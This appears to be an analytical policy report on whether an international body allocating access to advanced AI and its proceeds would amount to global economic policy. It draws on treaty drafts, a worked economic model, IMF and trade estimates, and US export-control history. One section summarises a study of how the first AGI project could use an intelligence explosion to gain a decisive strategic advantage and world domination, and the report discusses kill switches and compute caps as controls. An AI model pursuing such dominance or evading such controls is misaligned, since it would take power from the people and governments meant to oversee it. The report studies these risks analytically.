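# Allocating access to advanced AI and the wealth it produces as global economic governance

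## What would a body in charge of advanced AI have to allocate, and to whom?

A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. People and firms elsewhere buy access, download whatever the developers release, or do without. Researchers and company executives have proposed plans for an international body to build or supervise advanced AI, and several would also have the body decide which countries may use the systems and who gets a share of the money the systems earn. A body that makes either decision is an allocator. The proceeds are that money once it is paid out as profit shares, dividends, taxes or transfers. The plans mostly treat allocation as a means to safety, a reward for countries that accept limits on building AI themselves, but allocation may turn out to be the larger job.

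How much there is to allocate depends on what AI can do. Transformative AI is AI able to do most economically valuable work, and so to change the whole economy. Some definitions are stricter than others. *ETAI White Paper* (2024) uses the researcher Holden Karnofsky's definition, which is AI that brings about a transition comparable to or bigger than the agricultural or industrial revolution, in much less time. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) is far stricter, requiring machines to do every economically valuable task better than people and without their help. Mainstream economists now take the prospect seriously. In July 2026 a group including sixteen Nobel laureates warned, in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did.

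### Resources, access and proceeds

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, sort what could be shared by stage of production. The first stage covers the resources for developing AI: compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI systems), skilled people, data, and knowledge of how to train a model. Compute is probably the easiest of these to divide. A donor can ship chips, or offer cloud capacity that it can later expand, reduce or cut off. States could also pool compute, much as they pooled resources for particle physics at CERN. But each resource is of little use without the others, so a data centre does not help much in a country whose engineers have left.

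The body would next have to allocate access, meaning permission and practical ability to use a system that somebody else has built. A user may go through an application such as ChatGPT, or through a programming interface (API), which lets the customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's machines. A user may also download the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work. If anyone can download and run the weights, the model is called open-weight, and its developer cannot recall it afterwards. People who have permission to use a system may still be unable to afford it or connect to it. Dennis and colleagues calculate that in January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription, at $20 a month, cost at least a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries, and about a third of the world's people had no reliable internet connection.

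Proceeds are the most flexible thing to share, since the recipient can spend them on AI or on anything else. Companies could pay them directly. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI developers would promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. Governments could instead tax AI profits and raise their foreign aid, or a public fund could buy shares in AI companies and pay the dividends abroad. The record of foreign aid is not encouraging, since in 2023 only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the United Nations target of 0.7% of national income.

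Dennis and colleagues leave open whether every state should receive the same share, whether shares should follow population, whether the poorest states should get more or get it sooner, and which institutions should distribute the shares inside a country. They call these implementation questions, which seems to understate their importance. The choice between equal shares per state and equal shares per person, for example, determines who will be richer, since the first rule would give Tuvalu as much as India.

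They are more worried about coercion. A poorer country might come to rely on foreign AI for its growth and public services, and the supplier could then threaten to withdraw access unless the country adopted a policy the supplier wanted. A powerful state might also restrict a technology that would have spread through ordinary trade, then offer to ease the restriction in exchange for concessions. The threat works best where the supplier can cut off access immediately, as with an API or rented compute, and much less well with downloaded weights or money the recipient has already spent.

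*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) divides the subject differently, combining redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with training, and the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. Under this framework, sharing benefits includes withholding some things from some countries.

### Who might do the allocating

Companies already decide which countries get access to advanced AI. In January 2025, according to Dennis and colleagues, OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria or Venezuela, or in parts of Ukraine. Anthropic did not offer its Claude models in any of these places, or in Libya or Myanmar.

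A single government can also decide who gets access, by telling the companies on its territory whom they may serve. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) reported that the G7 summit of June 2026 discussed access to leading American models for "trusted partners". Somebody would have to decide who is trusted. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, meanwhile invited all countries to join China's own body, the World AI Cooperation Organisation. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a month later, according to *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (AsiaOne, 2026). They included Russia, Belarus and Venezuela, which had all been on OpenAI's list of excluded countries eighteen months before. China describes the organisation's purpose as cooperation and governance, which is well short of rationing access. But China also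 offers cheap or free models, which give a country an outside option, meaning the best it can do if another supplier refuses it.

The remaining candidate is an international consortium with power over the most advanced systems. None exists yet, though some company leaders have asked for something like it. OpenAI wants an international organisation that could coordinate the leading AI efforts and slow them down when necessary. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, presented such a plan in July 2026 partly as a way to spread AI's benefits beyond a handful of companies (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

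*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) outlined a "Frontier AI Collaborative", a public-private partnership that would acquire or develop advanced AI systems and distribute them. Membership could be a reward for countries that agreed to regulate AI more strictly or restrict its military use.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) went much further in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposing one secure facility with a monopoly on developing advanced AI. Its member states would forbid all other training runs above a set amount of computation. The suggested limit was 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual arithmetic steps in training a model). Cloud companies would block larger runs, and members would deny advanced chips to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. The consortium would start with scientific results, such as medical discoveries, which cost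 almost nothing to share with one more country. Later, once its general-purpose systems were safe enough, Hausenloy and colleagues expected them to produce enormous economic value, because they could automate a large fraction of the work people do. Members were to share this value "equitably". Hausenloy and colleagues call for a mechanism to do so but do not design one, and they set aside the question of political feasibility.

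### A draft treaty with numbers in it

A later plan is much more specific. In January 2026 the research organisation Forethought published a plain-English draft treaty for a body called "Intelsat for AGI", as an appendix to *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The draft defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task people do, more cheaply than they can, so AGI would also be transformative AI. The note is a work in progress, and its author expects to be wrong on many specifics. A footnote in the forum copy, *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, adds that the author is now less keen on the whole idea, partly because an explosive burst of AI progress now seems less likely to them. The draft is still the right plan to examine because it gives numbers whose effects can be checked.

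The name comes from the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, which the United States and its allies set up in 1964 to own and run a global satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how each member's share of the votes depended on its use of the system. The United States began with 60.1%, enough to block any decision, but it needed some allied votes to pass important ones. An agreement in force from 1973 capped the American share at 40%, and the organisation became a private company in 2001.

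The new body's nine founders would be the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries important to chipmaking (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Taiwan is at least as important to chipmaking, but the draft leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join. Other countries, including China, and companies worth more than $1 trillion could buy in later. Under the interim treaty, members would contribute money or services and share the profits in proportion to their investment. They would also need the body's approval to train any model above 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the 2023 MAGIC threshold.

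The equity would fall out like this:

| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10%, half in equal amounts per country and half by population | Unclear |
| Later buyers, in stages | 23% | Countries yes, companies no |

Members vote in proportion to their equity. Ordinary questions need only a simple majority, so the United States can decide them alone. Forethought acknowledges this and says the United States would probably not join on worse terms. Major decisions need two-thirds of the vote. These include the choice of company to build the AI, limits on the specification it must follow, when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, whether to exclude a would-be member, whether a non-member is in good standing, and how to enforce the agreements.

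How much the two-thirds requirement limits American power depends on whether equity without votes counts toward the total. If it does, the American share of the vote stays at 52%, as in the proposal's summary. The United States then needs nearly 15 more points, and the eight other founders can supply exactly 15. But companies hold equity without votes, and if they bought the whole 23% available to them and only the remaining 77 points counted, the American share would be 52 out of 77, or 67.5%. The United States would then have two-thirds on its own. The summary also requires the consent of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, which would prevent this, but the treaty text omits that requirement. The omission may well be a slip in a draft this rough, but the other founders' influence would depend on that clause.

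*My favourite version of an international AGI project* also proposes physical checks. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founding government would hold a kill switch and part of the encrypted weights. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that the United States might not accept the kill switches.

### Good standing

Countries that do not join can still benefit if they keep what the draft calls good standing. To do so, a country must verifiably not have tried to train a model above the 10^27 threshold without permission, and it must not have carried out cyber attacks or "other aggressive action" against members.

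In return, a country in good standing gets a share of the profits through the 10% of equity. It may buy API access to the models the body chooses to open up, and trade in the new products that AI makes possible. It also receives promises that nobody in the project will use AI to violate its sovereignty and that it will have a fair share of newly valuable resources. It may not buy frontier chips, which the draft reserves for members, so it has little prospect of becoming a producer of frontier AI.

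A country without good standing loses all of these things, and members stop any AI-related trade with it. That loss might be manageable today, but if AI did most valuable work, nearly all trade would probably be AI-related. Machinery designed by AI would presumably count, and an insurance policy priced by AI might too. If the terms are read literally, the country also loses the promise about its sovereignty, and it is odd to make that promise conditional.

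### What the draft leaves open

The proposal lacks the terms that would matter most from year to year to a country outside the founding group. Its summary promises "cheap restricted API access", but the treaty text offers only the ability to purchase it, with no price and no rule for setting one. The treaty text also has no terms on volume. If the data centres cannot serve everyone, somebody has to decide whether Indonesia's hospitals or Germany's carmakers wait.

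Which uses to permit is also an open question. Forethought wants the project to be able to speed up some applications, hold back others and ban the most dangerous ones. Few people would object to a ban on designing pathogens, but a body with that power could also allow AI for medicine and refuse it for chip design, or for industries that compete with those of its members.

Price, volume and use are not on the list of major decisions. By default, a simple majority would settle them, so the United States could decide them alone. Restrictions on use arguably fall under the deployment of models, which requires a two-thirds majority, but the draft leaves this unclear.

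Deciding who is in good standing at least requires the larger majority, but the judges would still be the members, who might also be alleged victims of the aggressive action or commercial rivals of the accused. The draft provides for an expert committee to rule, if necessary, on whether AGI has arrived, but it includes no comparable way to find out what a country has done, no standard of proof and no right of appeal. The body may also move the 10^27 threshold as techniques improve, so the members who apply the test could change it first. That power, too, is missing from the list of major decisions.

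The plan is a sketch, and a real treaty would surely fill some of these gaps. But a treaty cannot fix prices, quantities and permitted uses for decades, because they change with the technology. Someone will therefore have discretion, the freedom to decide case by case where no rule determines the result.

Whoever exercises this discretion sets the price and quantity of something that nearly every industry would use, decides which industries may use it, and directs income between countries. People call this economic policy when a national government does it at home. The thesis is that it is still economic policy when an international allocator does it, even if the allocator's charter lists only safety and shared benefit as its purposes.

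### A government of the world, or something less

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. It assumes that developers can make an AGI follow a specification. Someone must then write the specification and rule on unclear cases, and the obvious candidate is the project's own governing board. The board would therefore control how the AGI and its successors behave. If a large enough intelligence explosion followed, in which AI rapidly produced far more capable AI, the project would soon have superintelligence while everyone else had nothing close. Unless others acted quickly, it would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough for complete world domination. It might automate more than 99% of the economy, or disarm every other military without bloodshed. The project itself would decide whether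 to hand power back.

Forethought calls these examples speculative and does not treat the outcome as certain, since progress might hit bottlenecks or competitors might catch up. Much depends on how fast the explosion is, how long it lasts, and whether the project can sustain it without outside suppliers. The outcome also depends on the type of allocator. A private company is the least likely to end up ruling, because its home government can seize it. Other countries might restrain a single government by threatening war or by withholding parts of the chip supply chain. A consortium that contained the whole supply chain would be less vulnerable to either threat. Forethought nevertheless prefers a consortium of democracies, because its members can check one another and none of them is likely to want a dictatorship. Such a consortium may make dictatorship less likely, but countries outside it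 would still face a supplier with no rival.

The economic thesis is weaker than this and needs fewer assumptions. It would hold if access to advanced AI made a large difference to a country's output, the country had poor alternatives to the allocator's offer, and the allocator had real discretion over the terms. It does not require superintelligence, an explosion of any kind, military superiority, or the power to make anyone obey. All three conditions could hold even if the allocator were unable to stop a border war.

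Each of the three could fail, and the outside option is the most likely to. In early 2025, Dennis and colleagues judged that most of the world could use freely downloadable models near the frontier of AI capabilities. A country that can run a nearly equal model on its own machines need not care much what an allocator charges. Intelsat for AGI would change that over time by forbidding its members to train frontier models outside the project, stripping good standing from any other country that tried, and selling the best chips only to members.

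## Why would allocating AI amount to making economic policy?

Plenty of bodies ration valuable things without running an economy. A transplant service decides who gets a kidney, and a university decides who gets a place. The argument that an AI allocator would be different goes like this:

1. AI becomes a main input to production, as labour and capital are now.
2. The allocator sets how much AI a country may use, at what price and on what terms.
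3. The country has no close substitute for what the allocator supplies.
4. So the allocator's choices move the country's output, wages and public revenue.

Allocating AI amounts to economic policy partly because the allocator chooses among several options and can foresee roughly what each would do to a country's economy. An earthquake also changes output, wages and revenue, but it isn't a policy because nobody chooses it. The closest comparison is probably a central bank, which sets a short-term interest rate and leaves firms free to borrow or not. Setting that rate is still called monetary policy. Forethought's draft treaty leaves its members similar discretion over the price, volume and use of AI.

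### A country that rents half its labour

A small worked example shows how much can depend on the terms. Suppose a country's output Y follows the formula

Y = K^0.3 (L + M)^0.7

where K is capital such as buildings and machines, L is human labour and M is AI labour. One unit of M does the same work as one unit of L. The exponents give 30% of income to capital and 70% to labour, a conventional assumption for a rich country. Each input earns its marginal product, meaning the extra output that one more unit of it brings.

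Let K and L both be 10. Without AI, output is 10, the wage is 0.70 and the return on a unit of capital is 0.30. If M rises from 0 to 10, output rises to 16.2. Twice as much labour now uses the same capital, so the wage falls by 19% and the return on capital rises by 62%.

The price a country pays for AI matters as much as the quantity it gets. If residents own the AI, the country keeps the whole 16.2. If it must rent the AI from abroad at its marginal product, it pays 0.57 for each of the ten units, or 5.7 in all. National income then reaches only 10.6, and the foreign owner collects 91% of the gain.

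| Case | Output | National income | Wage | Return on capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| M = 10, owned at home | 16.2 | 16.2 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| M = 10, rented from abroad | 16.2 | 10.6 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| M = 8, from a free open-weight model | 15.1 | 15.1 | 0.59 | 0.45 |

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* includes the same leak in a more general model, where foreigners own a share of the AI and the earnings from that share go abroad. In that model, it makes no difference to people in the country whether foreigners or autonomous AI systems collect the money.

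The fee works like a 35% tax on output, and the country's parliament has no vote on the rate. If the allocator halved the fee, national income would rise by 27%, from 10.6 to 13.4. The allocator could also decide to return part of the fee as proceeds. The fee differs from a tax in that the country can lawfully refuse to pay it and do without AI.

Refusing would cut the country's output by 38%, from 16.2 back to 10, but its national income by only 5%, from 10.6 to 10, because it already pays nearly everything AI is worth to it. If the allocator supplied the same AI free, a cut-off would cost the country 6.2, and its government might accept a good deal of interference to avoid that. An allocator can therefore take most of the gain in money, or leave the money with the recipient and be able to threaten it with a larger loss. This is a problem for plans that offer cheap access as a benefit, because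 cheaper access gives the recipient more to lose.

People inside the country would disagree about how to respond to such a threat. In the example, a cut-off raises wages by 23% and lowers the return on capital by 38%, so workers might welcome a cut-off that employers dread. The allocator therefore influences how the country divides its income between workers and employers, even if it never considers this effect.

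### What happens to public revenue

Governments raise much of their money by taxing work. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) puts taxes at about a third of the cost of employing a worker across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Suppose the country in the example taxes wages at a third and capital income at a fifth. Its tax revenue falls from 2.93 without AI to 2.87 with rented AI, even though output is 62% higher, because wages fall and the largest new income goes abroad.

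Wossnig simulated this problem in much more detail, with households, firms, a government and a foreign owner who supplies the AI. In the simulation, the owner's licence fee equals about an eighth of output. Taxes on corporate profits, robots and AI usage mostly don't reach this fee, but a levy on the AI revenue earned in the country does, as does a tax withheld from the payment when it crosses the border. Foreigners gradually acquire about 70% of the country's capital.

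The one-eighth fee is an assumption, which Wossnig considers low. If the owner's pricing power grows as automation spreads, the fee reaches a quarter of output, or nearly half in the extreme case. The simulation is therefore poor evidence of how large the fee would be, but it helps show who could tax it. An allocator might respond to a tax by raising its price or threatening to leave, and a country with no other supplier would have little bargaining power.

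Countries that host the chips and the AI companies can tax AI more easily. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, says that a few rich countries can set tax rates on these resources while the rest must rent them. A treaty that determined where data centres go would therefore also determine which countries could tax them.

### A nearly equal model changes the answer

Suppose the country's computers could run a free open-weight model that supplied 8 units of AI labour, compared with 10 from the allocator's system. Output without the allocator would be 15.1, so losing access would reduce output by 7%, compared with 38% if there were no substitute.

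The substitute also limits what the allocator can charge. The country would pay up to 6.2 if it had no alternative, but at most 1.2 if it could use the open-weight model, so the fee of 5.7 would drive it away. A system that is 20% less productive therefore cuts the maximum fee by about four-fifths. The limit applies even if hardly anyone in the country uses the open-weight model, provided that switching is easy.

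Even if the model is free, the country has to pay for computers to run it. If it had to rent them abroad, and their owner charged the full marginal product of the AI labour they ran, national income would be 10.4 and most of the advantage would disappear. A downloaded model is a good outside option for a country that has its own chips or can rent them from several competing firms. Forethought's draft reserves frontier chips for members, which could matter more to other countries than any promise of access in the draft.

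### What the example assumes

The example holds capital fixed, which is reasonable for a few years. Over a longer period, the high return would attract investment. If capital grew until its return fell back to 0.30, the country would have 20 units of capital, output would reach 20 and the wage would return to 0.70. The fall in wages is therefore temporary in this example, while the effect on output grows. Losing access permanently would eventually halve output, or reduce it by 10% with the open-weight model.

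Ownership also becomes more important. The fee on the AI is now 7. If residents own the new capital, national income is 13. If foreigners own it, they take another 3 and national income is 10, the same as before AI arrived. The country's factories would then be twice as productive, but its people would be no richer. The drift of ownership in Wossnig's simulation leads to roughly this outcome.

The example also treats a unit of AI as a perfect replacement for a unit of human labour. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, which is infinite in the example and lower when people and machines need each other. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) identifies two thresholds for this elasticity. More AI lowers labour's share of income whenever the elasticity is above 1, but with the exponents used here, it lowers the wage only if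 the elasticity is above 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Between the two thresholds, workers earn more but receive a smaller share of total income. The paper's own calibration falls in this range, with 10% more AI raising the wage by about 0.35% and output by about 1.4%, and reducing labour's share by about 1%.

If AI does raise wages, workers no longer gain from a cut-off. They would want access, as their employers do, and the allocator's threat to cut it off would have less support inside the country.

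*Redistributive Policies* relaxes a different assumption. In its model, physical capital, which includes compute and robots, is hard to replace with more cognitive work, whether people or AI do it. Once AI can do all the cognitive work, hardware is the scarce input and its share of income rises towards 100%. An allocator that controlled the supply of chips would therefore hold nearly everything of value even if it gave models away, and much more than one that controlled only the models.

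### What economists have estimated

Numbers such as 38% come from assuming that AI already supplies half of all labour, which is far from the case today. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026) uses records of how people in different countries used Anthropic's models between January 2025 and February 2026 to estimate the value of the time AI currently saves. Pricing each hour at what the labour would have cost, it arrives at $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of GDP. In developing economies, virtually all of the value came from a small group of professionals, so a cut-off today would inconvenience a few offices in Lagos but hardly affect most Nigerians.

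Forecasts for the next decade are larger but still modest. The best known that treats access separately is by IMF economists. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, used the Fund's own model of the world economy, which tracks trade, investment and government policy in several regions at once. They gave each region a rise in productivity that depended on three things:

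- exposure, the share of jobs in occupations that AI is likely to affect strongly
- preparedness, an index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation
- access to AI technology, which they set at 1 for every region in the main scenarios

The three factors are multiplied together, so a region with no access gains nothing, no matter how well prepared it is. Under the more optimistic assumption about productivity, GDP after ten years is 5.4% higher in the United States than it would have been without AI, 4.4% higher in the European Union and Switzerland, 3.5% higher in China, and 2.7% higher in low-income countries. Under the pessimistic assumption, all the gains are about a third as large.

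Cerutti and colleagues then ran a scenario in which export restrictions and geopolitics halved access to AI for low-income countries and for emerging markets other than China. These regions lost about one percentage point of GDP on average relative to the main scenario, and the American gain became more than three times that of low-income countries. Emerging markets lost more than low-income countries did because they were better able to use AI.

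In another scenario, the poorer regions kept full access and raised their preparedness to the best level among their peers. For emerging Asia, this meant an index of 0.63 instead of 0.50, which increases its productivity gain in the model by about a quarter. Halving its access cuts the gain by half. A government in the region could therefore carry out every reform the IMF recommends and still end up behind if somebody else halved its access.

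One point of GDP is substantial, a recession's worth of output, but it is far below the numbers in the worked example. Some of the difference comes from the IMF model, which treats AI as making existing production more efficient. The model also has no foreign ownership, so no owner abroad can collect income from AI as in the example. The halving is the economists' assumption, not an estimate of what any real restriction would do.

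The underlying productivity estimates are also very uncertain. Cerutti and colleagues compare two forecasts for the United States that use the same framework. Daron Acemoglu assumes that firms will profitably hand 4.6% of tasks to AI within ten years, and estimates a total productivity gain of about 0.7%. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel assume 30% of tasks and larger savings on each, and estimate a gain of 6.8%. Estimates of how much of a gain an allocator could withhold therefore also differ about tenfold.

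The newest cross-country estimates are somewhat higher. Drawing on experiments, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Trade*, put the gain from AI on a typical task at about 30%. They multiplied this by each industry's exposure to AI and by the expected rise in the number of firms using it, then put the results into a model of trade among 76 economies. In the central scenario, AI adds 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in income per person, which raises income by roughly 1% to 10% after a decade. The United States and other economies with large finance and technology industries are near the top of that range.

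Most of the spread between countries comes from adoption. If every country used AI as much as the United States, even those that gain least would add about 0.7 points a year to labour productivity growth, instead of about 0.1. Filippucci and colleagues expect AI to widen existing gaps between countries. As a precedent, they cite a 2021 account by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz of how the countries that industrialised first pulled away from the rest. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) recounts Korinek and Stiglitz's further warning that AI might stop countries from growing rich by offering cheap labour. That would hurt countries that depend on call-centre work for customers abroad.

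All these forecasts treat AI as a tool for people who keep their jobs, so they are of little use for predicting the effects of transformative AI, for which the allocators in the plans are designing their rules. For the next few years, though, they suggest that an allocator could slow or speed a country's growth about as much as a bad or good set of national policies would, but could not determine whether its economy succeeds or fails.

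### Markets might do the spreading

One response is that AI will reach poorer countries anyway, so an allocator will have little to do. Dennis and colleagues take this seriously. Poorer countries have growing populations and rising incomes, so companies want to sell there, and software is easier to distribute than machinery.

The worked example supports this. The supplier earns 3.1 from renting out 5 units of AI labour, 5.7 from 10 units, and 10.1 from 20 units. The price falls as the quantity rises, but never fast enough to reduce total earnings. A supplier that cared only about money and could run its models cheaply would therefore sell as much as it could to anyone who could pay.

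Trade spreads the gains further. Filippucci and colleagues estimate that cheaper imports from countries that use AI account for up to half of the total gain in several countries of central and eastern Europe, and for even more in parts of Latin America. They also estimate that if a single country did not adopt AI, it would still gain a little from cheaper imports, but its exporters would face rivals whose prices had fallen. The net gains in this scenario were modest on average, which makes importing the products of AI a poor substitute for using it.

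Diffusion through markets doesn't help a country if the allocator is the only seller. Filippucci and colleagues leave out the production of AI, which they justify by assuming that competition among AI companies will pass the gains on to users through low prices. That assumption fits a market with several suppliers, but it would fit Intelsat for AGI poorly. Market diffusion is therefore a good reason to doubt that the world needs an allocator, but a weak reason to think an allocator with a monopoly would be harmless. Such a body would also have motives to ration access that a company lacks, above all safety.

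Large buyers could resist suppliers' terms to some degree. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) suggest that India might bargain for access on its own terms because it is OpenAI's second-largest market. They are pessimistic about most other countries. Foreign aid comes from many middle-sized donors, so a government that one donor refuses can try another, while the supply of advanced AI depends mainly on the United States and China. Wiaterek and Snoeij expect sharing under these conditions to strengthen the two suppliers and leave recipients dependent.

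### Organisations might set the pace

A different response is that lack of access is seldom what holds a country back. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to be transformative and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they expect human and organisational change to determine how fast society feels the effects. For instance, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years.

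There is good evidence that access to a technology does not guarantee its wide use. *Global AI Use Rises as Adoption Gap Continues to Widen* (Campus Technology, 2026) reports Microsoft figures showing that 70.1% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates use AI tools, compared with only 31.3% in the United States, where people have access and most of the leading companies are based. The computer boom was similar. Filippucci and colleagues report that information technology added 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth between 1995 and 2005. It added much less in Europe, where firms could buy the same computers but were slower to use them, particularly in services such as retail.

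How a bottleneck affects an allocator's power depends on where it is. Suppose that firms in the example can put only 5 of the 10 units to use. Output is then 13.3, and losing all access cuts it by 25% rather than 38%, which is still a large loss. But if the country can also run an open-weight model that supplies 8 units, losing the allocator's system does not reduce output, because its firms can use only 5 units anyway. A second-best model is enough when organisations are slow to put AI to use. Kapoor and colleagues expect both this slow adoption and the continued wide availability of highly capable models. If they are right about both, the case that an allocator would be making economic policy largely fails.

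They may not be right about the first point for long. A more capable system could require less reorganisation before a firm can use it, which would make the best system worth having for the firms that are slowest to change. Firms also adapt eventually. Filippucci and colleagues based their central scenario on the spread of computers and the internet. If AI instead spreads as slowly as electricity did, the average gain over the decade is about 40% smaller, but dependence would keep growing after the decade ended.

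Electricity also shows that a technology can arrive slowly and still be a matter for economic policy. Narayanan and Kapoor count it as a "normal" technology in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). Yet governments around the world regulate what power companies may charge and whom they must serve, because once factories and homes depended on electricity, those decisions were too important to leave to the supplier.

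### Selling, rationing and governing

Oil exporters and chipmakers already ration things that every economy needs. When Arab exporters cut supplies in 1973, the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months and importing countries went into recession. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, decides whose orders to fill first when it cannot fill them all. Neither Saudi Arabia nor Nvidia governs the world, so the claim that an AI allocator would do so needs an explanation.

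The oil exporters' decisions in 1973 shaped economic policy in every importing country, and finance ministers treated them accordingly. If an AI allocator had only that much influence, allocating AI would still amount to making economic policy. Whether the allocator would also be governing is a separate question, and answering it requires a definition of governing.

The political scientist David Easton defined politics as the authoritative allocation of values for a society. *General Theory in Political Science* (1972) explains, in a critique of Easton's work, that "values" here means valued things. These include wealth as well as less tangible goods. Allocation covers dividing up scarce things and choosing between aims that cannot all be met. An allocation is authoritative when the people it affects consider themselves bound to accept it. Ordinary buying and selling falls outside the definition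 because it is voluntary.

An AI allocator clearly allocates valued things, and it would choose between incompatible aims whenever it held back a useful system because the system was dangerous. It is less clear that its decisions would be "authoritative". In *The Political System* (1953), Easton wrote that a policy is authoritative when people "consider that they must or ought to obey it", even if only because they fear the consequences. Charging a high price still seems to fail this broad test. A country that pays 5.7 for AI because it has no better offer is accepting a bad bargain, not obeying an order.

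Rules about conduct are different. Under Forethought's draft, a country must respect a limit on training models to keep its good standing, whereas oil exporters have never made their customers promise not to drill for oil. A country that gave up its own AI programme because losing access would do it too much harm would be accepting a rule it had no part in making, and by Easton's test the allocation behind that rule is authoritative.

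The allocator could also enforce its rules more precisely than an oil exporter can. Oil is interchangeable, so a country under embargo can buy from a third party, as the United States did in 1973. A company that supplies AI through an API knows which customer sends each request and can often tell what the request is for, so it could enforce a ban on particular uses, which no oil exporter can do.

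Easton was writing about a society, and it is debatable whether the world is one. This matters less than it might seem, because the allocator's decisions would take effect within particular societies, between the workers and the owners of capital in each. They would also bind some countries much more than others. China has its own models and could treat the rule on training as an opening offer in a negotiation, while a small country with no chips and no supplier except the allocator would probably treat it as law.

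## Have governments and companies already used access to AI as an instrument of policy?

In January 2025 the United States came close to allocating AI country by country. A week before Joe Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the Diffusion Rule. The next administration dropped it in May, before its main requirements took effect. It is still the closest thing to a rulebook for allocating AI, and the government that wrote it had something valuable to withhold.

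### A cap on each country's chips

The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. It also required one for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains. Exceptions divided the world into three groups. Eighteen allies, among them Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect a refusal. All other countries, including India, Brazil, Poland and Israel, could buy chips up to a cap.

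The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) gives the default cap as 790 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed summed across all the chips a country imports. That is about 50,000 Nvidia H100s, the standard AI chip at the time, and it had to last until the end of 2027. Elon Musk's xAI had already installed twice as many in one data centre in Memphis. Every country in the group had the same default cap, so Malta could import as many chips as India. BIS set up a dashboard of country allocations.

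A government could raise its cap by up to 100% if it gave the United States satisfactory national security commitments. A White House fact sheet on the rule described these as agreements to align a country's export controls, technology security and clean energy efforts with American ones. These conditions are fewer than those on an IMF loan, but they reach into domestic policy.

The arrangement closely resembles the coercion that Dennis and colleagues warn about, in which a powerful state eases a restriction in return for concessions. BIS gave national security and foreign policy as its aims, and much of the rule does look like an attempt to stop chips reaching China through third countries. *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* (Park, 2026) describes it in roughly those terms. But clean energy has little to do with smuggling. The main aim was probably security, with some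 leverage added because the opportunity was there.

Poland had a cap even though it is a NATO ally. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which make products essential to the chip supply chain and could withhold them, were all in the best group and had no cap. Park argues that the United States cannot slow China's progress much without the cooperation of such countries. In 2023 Japan agreed, at American urging, to restrict its exports of chipmaking equipment, although some in Tokyo feared China's reaction.

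Nobody learned how many governments would have signed. In May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule. The new administration said it had "stifled American innovation", according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

### Deals in place of a rule

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records that BIS promised a replacement. But Donald Trump was already making deals with individual countries. That week he visited the Gulf, where the United Arab Emirates won American support for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. In return, it promised to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as its own, and to bring its national security rules closer to American ones. In November 2025 the Commerce Department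 approved chip sales to G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, a Saudi one. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s if it met security and reporting requirements.

The aims were commerce and leverage as well as security. The promise about security rules affected Emirati domestic policy, as the Diffusion Rule's assurances would have. The promise to invest went further by influencing where the country put its savings. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) counts capital and energy as the Gulf states' strengths in this kind of bargaining; a poorer country would have had to offer something else.

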